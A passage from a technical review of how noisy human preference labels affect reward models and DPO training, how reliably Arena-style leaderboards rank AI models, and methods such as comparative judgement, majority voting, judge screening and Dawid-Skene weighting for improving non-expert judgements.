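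Asking the same judge again can distinguish these cases, but measuring agreement between two judges can't. Most datasets can't be used for this repeat check, and some don't show which labels came from the same person. Jha examined four public datasets and found that HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators and that no two people judged the same item in PRISM.

Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for those in the training groups. The small drop suggests, though not decisively, that the contractors had broadly similar preferences. But the same company had hired and instructed them all, and the researchers caution that they were training the model to match this particular group's preferences and their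 own instructions to the group.

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of pairs when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69.00% of pairs for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Some of the disagreement about overall preference may therefore have come from different values about how to weigh the two, rather than from mistakes.

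### What label noise does to a trained model

Several groups have deliberately flipped preference labels and measured the effect on the trained models. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for summaries and chatbot dialogue. Since nobody knows the true quality of such texts, they trained a large reward model and used its scores as the standard. They had a smaller model write pairs of answers, labelled each pair according to those scores, and corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels. They then trained the smaller model on the labels with DPO and measured how often the large model scored its new answers above its old ones.

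Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise reduced the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. This roughly matches the number of extra labels needed to make up for noise, which rises slowly at first and then very steeply. The trained model still beat the original more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, but with 50% wrong, training made the model worse.

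Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise: label flips that were equally likely for every pair, flips that were more likely for close pairs, and random errors in the underlying scores. All three did about the same harm. None of them favours a particular kind of answer, so the reassuring results apply only to random error, not to biases that labellers share.

Later experiments also show that flipped labels harm plain DPO. Luo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of the labels, and the trained model's quality fell steadily as the share rose. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, and every method got worse, including those designed to withstand noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also found sharp falls in accuracy. Its method lets the chance of an error depend on features of the answers, such as their length, which is more realistic than assuming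 that all errors are equally likely.

Luo and colleagues also propose a correction that gives less weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, and eventually reverses some of them. In their tests, a model trained this way on corrupted labels had a higher win rate than an ordinary DPO model trained on the original labels. Repairing the added errors can't fully explain this result, because the original labels didn't contain them. The original labels may have contained other mistakes, or the correction may just suit this test.

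The original labels quite likely contain mistakes. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a sample from UltraFeedback, although the reward model could be wrong in some of those cases. Errors are still difficult to find. When the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels, their method gave a flipped label a higher suspicion score than an untouched one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

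Developers can also change or discard doubtful labels. In *RLTHF*, researchers flipped every label that conflicted with their model's output, about 25% of the labels in a dialogue dataset and 20% in a summary dataset. Models trained on the changed labels improved more than models trained on the originals. The researchers conclude that they corrected more mistakes than they introduced. This is plausible, but they may also have removed minority opinions, and a more uniform set of labels is easier to learn from whether or not it is more accurate.

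The evidence on discarding labels is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that removing low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of noise, but Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering human labels generally made their reward model less accurate. Labels that contractors were unsure about were less useful than confident ones but still better than nothing, and leaving out the contractors who agreed least with others didn't help. This makes sense if those labels were right more often than not. By the formula for random error, a label that is right 60% of the time is about a ninth as useful as one that is right 80% of the time. Filtering is more likely to help when some labels are worse than chance, or when a developer has more data than they can use.

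Filtering the test data, however, makes a model look more accurate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs where a participant had called one answer "much better", because people were very inconsistent about the "slightly better" pairs. This was a sensible way to get cleaner labels, but accuracy on those pairs probably overstates how well the models predict people's choices in general.

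### Does human agreement cap a model's accuracy?

Researchers often treat the human agreement rate as the highest accuracy a model could reach. Lv and colleagues, for example, call their 71.4% agreement rate a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. Their model correctly predicted 65.68% of held-out labels. They conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs, but this depends on why the judges disagreed.

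Suppose first that all pairs are equally hard. By the formula given earlier, each judge then picks the better report with probability

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.714 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + √0.428) / 2 ≈ 0.83

A model that always picked the better report would match a single judge 83% of the time. This is above the supposed limit of 71.4% because the model, unlike a second judge, would make no mistakes.

Now suppose that judges all agree on a share f of the pairs and toss coins for the rest. Their agreement rate is f + (1 − f) / 2. Setting this equal to 0.714 gives f = 0.428. The best possible model would be right on those pairs and match a judge on half of the others:

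0.428 + 0.572 / 2 = 0.714

The agreement rate is the limit only in this extreme case. The limit is also higher when the test labels are majority votes, as they were for Lv and colleagues, because a majority of three judges is wrong less often than one judge. The middle row of the table assumes that difficulty varies smoothly from obvious pairs to coin flips (a beta distribution with the same agreement rate).

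| How difficulty varies | Best match to one judge | Best match to a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally hard | 83% | 92% |
| Smooth range from obvious to coin flip | 79% | 85% |
| Unanimous pairs and coin flips only | 71% | 71% |

The model's 65.68% is therefore between 6 and 26 percentage points below the best possible result. If the middle row is about right, the gap is 19 points, which leaves a lot of room for better models. These calculations assume that the model has no information about who is judging. If disagreement comes from firm differences in taste, a model given each judge's taste could in principle match nearly all of their choices.

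Comparisons of Reddit post summaries provide a rough test of whether people disagree because they make mistakes or because some pairs are so close that they choose at random. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single contractor agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three contractors agreed with them 77% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and everyone made independent errors, the majority should have agreed with researchers about 78% of the time. If all the disagreement came from random choices on close pairs, the majority would have done no better than one contractor. The result is much closer to the first prediction, which suggests that many of the disagreements were mistakes that a good model could avoid. Long research reports of similar quality may include more pairs that are too close to call.

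Some models have matched human choices as often as people agree with each other, or slightly more often. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained predicted contractors' choices 72.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as the contractors agreed with each other. In *HREF*, an evaluation method based on GPT-4 Turbo matched human choices 67.4% of the time, compared with 67.0% for other people, though a difference this small could be due to chance. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with researchers slightly more often than crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from crowdworkers' labels. The comparison used only about 320 pairs, but the result is what we would expect if training averages out some of the individual crowdworkers' errors.

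A model's accuracy on noisy test labels can also understate how often it is right. If all pairs are equally hard, a model that picked the better report every time would still be marked wrong on 17% of a single judge's labels. When judges share a bias, accuracy can instead overstate how often the model is right. If they all favour longer reports, a model that does the same will match their labels very well and still often pick the worse report.

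Adding a third judge to each pair doesn't help determine which row of the table is closest to the truth, because with two options and no ties, the agreement rate already determines the share of unanimous pairs. A fourth judge would add some new information. With 71.4% agreement, all four would choose the same report in about 47% of pairs if every pair were equally hard, and in about 50% if judges disagreed only on pairs where each of them was choosing at random. The difference is small, but a dataset with over 5,000 pairs is large enough to detect it.

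## Can human comparisons rank AI models reliably?

Human comparisons can reliably rank a few AI models that differ clearly in quality, even when judges disagree about many individual answers. They are much less reliable for models of similar quality, whose order can change with a different group of judges, a different mix of questions or even a handful of votes.

### How votes become a leaderboard

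On the best-known public leaderboard, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a user types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for one answer or declares a tie. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the site counts a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss, so a tie is worth half a win to each model. The site then converts the resulting scores to the Elo scale.

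Averaging cancels independent errors. If some voters misread an answer or click the wrong button, their mistakes help each model about equally often. The remaining random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes.

Suppose one model beats another in 52% of votes and nobody declares a tie. The 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(0.25 / n) on either side of the observed win rate, where n is the number of votes. To exclude 50%, it must extend less than two percentage points, so

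n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400

| Win rate | Gap in Elo points | Votes needed to exclude 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 9,600 |
| 52% | 14 | 2,400 |
| 55% | 35 | 380 |
| 60% | 70 | 90 |

If 52% is the true win rate, 2,400 votes will detect the difference only about half the time, because the observed rate is as likely to fall below 52% as above it. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 4,900 votes. If carelessness flips 20% of votes at random, a 52% preference shows up as 51.2%, and it takes about 6,700 votes to have the same chance of detecting it as 2,400 careful ones.

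More votes don't reduce a bias that voters share. Suppose two models are equally good, but 4% of voters always choose the one with more attractive formatting and the rest split evenly. That model will win 52% of the time. After 100,000 votes, the 95% confidence interval will run from about 51.7% to 52.3%, which looks like conclusive evidence that the model is better.

### Do experts and crowdworkers rank models in the same order?

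Changing the judges may change the bias. Jha tested this with MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), 227 people took part, and "expert" meant someone with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

The two experts on each pair gave different answers 50.1% of the time, which left no expert majority on those pairs. Jha's main analysis therefore used only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and crowdworkers gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs (about 265), and in the remaining disagreements one group called a tie.

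Jha describes 9.2% as a minimum, because pairs on which both groups are unanimous are probably easier than average. But the figure depends heavily on how split votes count. If every split counts as a tie, the two groups pick opposite winners in only 2.5% of the full dataset (the same 265 or so of 10,461 pairs). If a split counts as a win for answer A whenever one judge chose it, the figure is 29.8%.

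The reversals also don't prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose four judges from a single group each independently pick the better answer 82% of the time. If they are split into two pairs, and only the cases where both pairs agree internally are kept, the pairs will still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. A better test, which Jha doesn't report, would be to pair each expert with a crowdworker and see whether these mixed pairs contradict each other less often than the expert and crowdworker pairs do.

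Despite the reversals, experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order. Jha found the same pattern in votes on MT-bench, a set of 80 questions designed to distinguish between models. The benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons but ranked its six models identically.

Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Each model took part in about 3,500 comparisons, so random disagreement alone would typically shift its win rate by about one point. The two groups' preferences therefore probably differ slightly, but not enough to change the ranking of these six models.

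### What happens with more models

Two neighbouring models change places when the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points and assumes that it follows a normal distribution. The six models' win rates spanned about 20 points. Fitting more models into the same range, evenly spaced, brings neighbours closer together:

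| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that two given neighbours swap | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | over 0.99 |

As a check, Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons and found that at least one of the six models changed rank in 28% of the resamples, which matches the estimate. The match seems to be partly a coincidence, because the estimate assumes evenly spaced models and the real ones weren't. Two of them were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha gives that pair alone a 38% chance of swapping. Applying the same method to the actual gaps gives about a 60% chance that at least one of the six models changes rank.

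The estimate also assumes that the shifts are independent between models, and six models are too few to check this. Jha's paper is a single-author preprint, and Jha plans to release the code once a venue accepts the paper. The exact probabilities therefore deserve little weight. The general conclusion is safer because it requires only that different groups have slightly different preferences and that large leaderboards contain models with similar scores.

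One swap is a mild failure, though. With 20 evenly spaced models, several neighbouring models would probably change places, but the two groups' win rates would still correlate at about 0.96. A change of judges could easily reverse the order of two similar models, but it would hardly ever move the best model to the middle of the ranking.

### Who votes, and what they ask

LMArena (2026) claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. Anyone can vote, so the voters are volunteers rather than a representative sample of AI users. By 21 August 2026, LMArena's text leaderboard had used more than 7.9 million votes to rank 394 models, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*.

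Voters write their own questions, so they know what they wanted from the answer, while a hired judge has to guess. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes mistakes hard for them to notice. Huang and colleagues note that common topics have included poetry and film recommendations, where tastes vary and strong models may be hard to tell apart.

Voters also respond to presentation. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, observes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do better. Arena can adjust for this by adding differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model:

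log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + β × (style of A − style of B)

Here, s is a model's score, and "style" stands for several measures, including answer length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, each with its own β. The scores and the β values are estimated together from the votes. Their effects can be separated because style varies from answer to answer, so the usually wordier model sometimes gives the shorter answer.

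Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41. If A's answers are typically one unit longer and the length coefficient β is 0.25, length accounts for 0.25 of that. The remaining 0.16 means A would win about 54% of the time if their answers were equally long. Arena later added a similar adjustment for sentiment because recent models had become more emotionally expressive.

The adjustment can penalise useful detail along with mere length. It also can't correct for anything that nobody has measured, such as confident mistakes that voters don't notice. (In 2026, according to Mehr News, Arena added a separate measure of factual accuracy, which extracts claims from the answers and checks them.)

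### How few votes can decide first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. In one set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such votes have an unusually large effect because a model expected to win nine times in ten falls 0.9 wins short of expectation when it loses, compared with 0.5 in an even match.

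| Leaderboard | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

This is a worst case, since the method searches for the most influential votes. Removing two votes at random would hardly ever change the leader. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. But Huang and colleagues also tested rankings that account for confidence intervals, and in some of these a model that was alone in first place lost that position after they removed a small share of the votes.

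One suggested explanation for MT-bench's sturdier rankings is that it uses expert judges and carefully chosen questions. This may be right, but MT-bench ranks only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would also make the rankings sturdier, whoever the judges were. Basketball results give some support to this simpler explanation. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team, even though game results don't depend on judges' preferences.

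Manipulation is a more practical worry than missing votes. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of about 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. Random votes can also reorder models whose scores are nearly equal. In another study they cite, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved models by up to five places.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

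Developers can also choose which scores to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies had tested many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and could withhold all but the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. If a developer tests several equally good versions and publishes only the highest score, luck will probably have made that score too high.

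Researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. This is true, since with intervals of about ±21 points, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points roughly a quarter of the time. But the reply doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer with many private versions could exploit that noise.

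The more important disagreement is about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation but reported inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that new votes would soon remove it.

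Arena's figure of 11 points is plausible if the versions are identical. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high, or somewhat less if some votes are ties. If the selected model then collected another 27,000 votes, the 11 points would shrink to about one. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require versions that voters actually like more or less than each other, and further votes wouldn't remove that kind of gain.

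Arena considers such a gain legitimate because it helps developers find their best model. That argument assumes that the version voters like best is also the best one to use, and that the developer releases it. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to voters. Arena changed its policies as a result.

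Singh and colleagues also argue that large companies learn more from the site. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7%. In their experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters.

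Arena denies favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also promised to label scores "provisional" when a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, until the released model had another 2,000 votes.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which had submitted models to the leaderboard. They disclose that they began the study after finding that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. Arena sells evaluation services to the companies whose models it ranks, a business that had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). This gives Arena a reason to keep its customers happy, though it doesn't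 show that the rankings are unfair.

### Arena in late 2026

The leading models were still very close in late November 2026. These scores for 23–29 November are from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on a Chinese technology site:

| Place | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ± 5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 ± 8 | 5,611 |
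| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1,512 ± 6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 18,959 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,030 |

First-place Carbon leads second-place Argon by 7 points, so it should beat Argon about 51% of the time. That gap is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the votes aren't enough to tell which model is better. They are enough to separate Carbon from Claude Opus 5.5, which is 20 points lower. But the models in fifth to tenth place are all within 6 points of each other, so their order means very little.

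Votes accumulate quickly. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed Argon at 1,525 ± 9 points from 4,892 votes in mid-October. Once Argon had six times as many votes, its interval had narrowed to ± 5. The published intervals are close to those predicted by a simple calculation of random error, and they make no allowance for biased voters.

The order also depends on the task. No OpenAI model was in the top ten on the general leaderboard that week, but four were in the top ten for web development. The top ten for web development spanned 77 points, compared with 26 on the general leaderboard, so voters seem to find it easier to tell the leading models apart on that task.

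Arena has had an expert ranking since November 2025. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 1,465 to 1,460 on general questions but trailed it by 1,440 to 1,545 on expert ones. With a 105-point lead, Claude would win about 65% of the time. This is one of the most striking examples among 139 models, so most pairs will have changed less.

Arena's help page describes the expert ranking as based on prompts created by expert contributors, so both the voters and the questions differ from those on the general leaderboard. A difference between the two rankings therefore may not mean that experts choose differently. Finding out whether the voters or the questions matter more would require experts and other users to judge the same answers, as they did for MultiPref.

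Other public rankings show close results more clearly. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, which also uses human votes, gives models with close results the same rank. In a March 2026 version, two models tied for first and three tied for third.

### Which uses tolerate noisy choices

Noisy votes can show whether a new model is clearly better than an old one. If people prefer the new model 60% of the time, about 200 votes give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a random fifth of the votes were reversed, about 550 votes would give the same chance.

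Human comparisons can't reliably pick a winner from several nearly equal models. Jha calculates that two models need to be about 4.3 percentage points apart before a change of judges has less than a 5% chance of reversing their order. That is roughly 30 Elo points, slightly more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena in late November. Jha's judges and models were different from Arena's, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that collecting more votes from the same people would not settle the order.

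Single labels are the least reliable because there is nothing to average. Hwang and colleagues recommend using paired preferences to compare systems that write research reports, but not to assess single reports. When they compared an AI judge's scores with experts' preferences, the rank correlation was 0.40 for the six systems and 0.25 for single reports. At 0.40, the two rankings would agree on only about 70% of pairs of systems. The correlation for systems rose to 0.70 when they left out Elicit, whose reports they may have spoiled by reformatting.

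A dataset can therefore be adequate for ranking models but not for checking individual decisions. In MultiPref, the experts' votes and the crowdworkers' votes put six models in the same order, but the two groups might give opposite answers when used to check an AI judge's decision on a particular pair.

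## What makes non-expert comparisons more reliable?

Collecting more judgements is the most dependable way to reduce random error, and it seems to account for much of the benefit that people attribute to comparison itself. Screening can remove some careless judges. Errors that most non-experts share are harder to reduce. The measures most likely to help, such as expert examples and pairs with known answers, all rely on an outside judgement of quality.

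### Comparing instead of scoring

Supporters of comparative judgement argue that people are bad at giving absolute marks. Some examiners are harsher than others, for example, so an essay's mark depends partly on who marks it. A harsh examiner who compares two essays is equally harsh to both, so harshness doesn't affect which one they choose.

Benton and Gallacher tested whether this benefit requires anyone to make a comparison. They had real comparisons between GCSE essays, and marks that 17 other examiners had each given to all the same essays. They replaced each real comparison with an artificial one. For example, if a judge had compared essays 131 and 20, Benton and Gallacher looked up one examiner's marks for both and recorded a win for the essay with the higher mark, or picked the winner at random if the marks were equal. They then fitted the usual model and checked how well the scores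 predicted the students' other results.

| Method | Examiner time per essay | Correlation with English Language coursework | Correlation with English Literature GCSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 minutes | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted | 7 minutes | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks, adjusted | 14 minutes | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 23.5 minutes | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Artificial comparisons | 94 minutes | 0.56 | 0.65 |
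| Average of all 17 marks | 119 minutes | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The artificial comparisons predicted the other results about as well as the real ones, and the small differences mean little with fewer than 130 students. The gain over a single mark therefore seems to have come largely from having about 13 judgements of each essay and a model that ignores examiners' harshness. Statistical adjustment also helped, and it took no extra examiner time. In the "adjusted" rows, the researchers subtracted each examiner's average mark and divided by the spread of that examiner's marks.

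Each real comparison took about half as long as marking one essay (a rough estimate from a questionnaire) and provided a judgement on two. But unlike a mark, a comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was. This may be why two adjusted marks predicted the other results at least as well as 13 real comparisons, and took less time.

Comparing essays didn't make the examiners rely more on length either. Very short essays did badly under both methods, and very long ones did no better than essays of average length.

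These were experienced examiners with a mark scheme, so the results may not apply to non-experts. In *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024) worked with 14 undergraduates who had never rated children's writing. The students judged 183 texts in which pupils in the last two years of primary school described a school to an alien. Two students scored each text against five benchmarks, example texts with fixed scores and notes on their strengths and weaknesses. The other twelve compared the texts in pairs, and six of them had half an hour of training first.

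| | Two students with benchmarks | Six trained students comparing | Six untrained students comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements per text | 2 | about 15 | about 15 |
| Total time | about 8 hours | about 24 hours | about 24 hours |
| Reliability | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with benchmark scores | | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The students with benchmarks got more reliable scores in a third of the time. The two methods' scores correlated at 0.87, which is about as high as their reliabilities allow, so both methods seem to have measured nearly the same quality. However, another two students might not have agreed so well, and the benchmark scores bunched in the middle of the scale, which makes it harder to tell a good text from a very good one.

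Training made little difference to reliability. The trained students' scores did match the benchmark scores more closely, but the students had practised on the benchmark texts and may just have learned those examples.

Benchmarks could save far more time with long texts, because a rater who knows the examples reads only one new text per judgement. At 300 words a minute, two raters would need about 56 hours in total to each read 100 reports of 5,000 words, plus a few hours for the examples. Making 20 comparisons per report would take about 560 hours. Two ratings may not be enough for texts this long, so that would be worth testing. Someone also has to choose good benchmarks for each kind of task. Expert raters chose the ones in this study, and Bouwer and colleagues describe an alternative in which judges compare a sample of texts and researchers then pick benchmarks from the resulting scale.

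The best way to isolate the effect of the format is to have the same people both compare and rate the same items. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 experts did this for 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W (where 1 means they all produced the same order), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. These values correspond to average rank correlations between two experts of about 0.74 and 0.62. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

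Each expert had made about 24 comparisons per painting for each quality but given only one rating, which gave the comparisons an advantage. The researchers report that comparisons still did better with equal numbers of judgements, which suggests that the format itself can help. But an expert can take in two paintings at a glance, which isn't possible with two long reports. For text, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* cites machine translation research in which annotators agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than when they marked the errors in one at a time.

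Comparing texts doesn't guarantee good results, though. In *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* (Şahin, 2021), English instructors compared 35 learners' texts about 20 times each. The reliability was only 0.72, and the scores correlated at 0.51 with rubric marks.

### More judges or more pairs?

If three judges are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

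p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each judge is right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 93% of the time, so two extra judges remove more than half of the errors. The gain is smaller when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose all judges pick the wrong text on the same 8% of pairs and their other errors are independent. Half of each judge's errors are then shared, and a majority of three is right 90% of the time. Even a very large panel would be right only 92% of the time.

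| Share of each judge's errors that everyone makes | One judge | Majority of three | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 100% |
| Half | 84% | 90% | 92% |
| Three quarters | 84% | 87% | 88% |
| All | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Majority votes also raised agreement in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). The three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 AI models answered the same yes-or-no question about each short political text, such as whether it concerned taxes. The models' average agreement with the students' majority answer was 0.08 higher than with a single student's, on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The researchers warn that a majority can overrule a reasonable minority interpretation, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

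A developer with a fixed budget can have three people judge each pair, or have one person judge each of three times as many pairs. The second option is usually better for training a model. By the earlier formula for random error, a label's value is roughly proportional to (2p − 1)², where p is its chance of being right. That quantity is 0.46 for one judge who is right 84% of the time and 0.74 for the majority of three such judges. Three single labels on different pairs are therefore worth 1.39, almost twice as much as one majority label.

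A majority label costs as much as three single labels but is worth at most 2.25 of them, however accurate the judges are.

Repeated judgements of the same pair are more useful when individual labels matter, as in a test set, where models are scored against each label. They are also the only way to measure agreement. A few hundred repeated pairs are enough, since 400 give an agreement rate to within about four or five percentage points.

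Developers who want majority labels can also get them with fewer judgments by asking a third judge only when the first two disagree. This gives the same labels as having all three judge every pair. If judges are right 84% of the time, the first two agree on 73% of pairs, so each pair needs 2.27 judges on average instead of 3.

When essays are being placed on a scale, the equivalent remedy is to collect more comparisons per text. Thwaites and colleagues mention a later study of theirs in which the essays covered a narrower range of ability. Crowdworkers could still match linguists' concurrent validity, but they needed more comparisons to reach a satisfactory level.

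### Screening out careless judges

Screening can begin before anyone judges a text. Thwaites and colleagues chose Prolific because two earlier studies had found that Prolific and its rival CloudResearch provided better data than Amazon Mechanical Turk. They then surveyed 400 Prolific users about their attitudes to language. The survey included open attention checks, which told people which answer to give, and disguised ones, such as the statement "Well-written texts contain no words". The researchers excluded anyone who failed a check or who answered "strongly agree" to more than 80% of the 42 items that used an agreement scale.

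Only ten people (2.5%) failed the screening checks, so the checks probably had little effect. The crowdworkers who went on to judge the essays did well, but the study had no unscreened group to compare them with, so the effect of the checks can't be measured.

Other checks use the comparisons themselves. In *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, the researchers excluded a judge who showed at least two of three warning signs:

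- an average of less than 20 seconds per comparison
- choosing the text on the left at most 10% or at least 90% of the time
- choices that fitted the overall scale unusually poorly (an infit score at least two standard deviations above the average)

Infit measures how surprising a judge's choices are, given the scores that the whole panel produced:

infit = sum of (x − p)² / sum of p(1 − p)

Here x is 1 if the judge chose the left-hand text and 0 otherwise, and p is the model's probability of that choice. A judge who errs as often as the model expects has an infit of about 1. Suppose a judge makes ten comparisons, and in each the model gives the better text an 80% chance of winning. Infit is 1 if the judge picks the weaker text twice, and 2.1 if the judge picks it five times, as someone guessing might.

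Each sign alone would exclude some careful judges. A judge whose choices don't depend on position still has about a 2% chance of picking the same side in at least nine of ten comparisons. With five comparisons, which was the minimum, the chance of picking the same side every time is 6%. Infit is just as unreliable with so few comparisons. In the example, a careful judge has about a 3% chance of picking the weaker text in at least five of ten comparisons.

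Excluding judges only when they show two signs of carelessness protects careful judges, but it also keeps many careless ones. Suppose a judge spends 30 seconds on each pair and then tosses a coin. If five upsets in ten are enough for a fit warning, this judge will trigger one 62% of the time. They will show the other sign, one-sided choices, only about 2% of the time, so the rule will nearly always keep them. The rule excluded only one judge from each of the two experiments. Perhaps nearly all of these volunteers were careful, but the rule would have missed judges who guessed slowly.

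A judge whose choices fit poorly with the others' can have a good reason. Suppose eight of ten judges prefer the essay with better language and two prefer the one with the better argument. Two judges picked at random agree 64% of the time. If a researcher removes the two dissenters for poor fit, agreement rises to 100%, but the scores no longer reflect the quality of the argument. Thwaites and colleagues kept both of their poorly fitting crowdworkers because they might have contributed useful information.

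This objection is less persuasive for non-experts than for experts, whose unusual choices are more likely to rest on knowledge. But a researcher can't tell from poor fit alone whether a judge is guessing or has noticed something the others missed. Repeated pairs can help distinguish the two. A researcher can also fit the model with and without the doubtful judges. If the ranking hardly changes, it matters little whether they are excluded.

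The minimum reading time should rise with the number of words, but a judge can still leave the page open and do something else. A question about a detail near the end of each text would be a better check of whether the judge got that far, though a judge could search for the answer without reading the rest.

Attention checks don't test competence. Nakamura and colleagues recruited only native English speakers with an approval rating of at least 95% on the platform, and required them to pass every attention and bot check. These crowdworkers still agreed with the PhD students less than the AI models did. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers could easily spot an answer to the wrong question but missed factual errors.

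### Weighting judges by their accuracy

Instead of excluding judges, a statistical model can give some of them less weight. Dawid and Skene proposed the best-known method in 1979, for doctors' records of patients. When two or more judges have compared the same pairs, a simple version works like this:

1. Take the majority choice on each pair as the provisional answer.
2. Estimate each judge's accuracy, a, from how often the judge matches these answers.
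3. Count the votes again, giving each judge a weight of log(a / (1 − a)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, compared with 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time and 0 for one who guesses. One 90% judge therefore outvotes five 60% judges. (The full method keeps a probability for each answer. It also estimates separate error rates for each kind of answer, so it can detect a judge who favours the left-hand text.)

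Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, builds the same idea into the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each judge a number η (eta), the probability that the judge's choice follows the common scale instead of reversing it:

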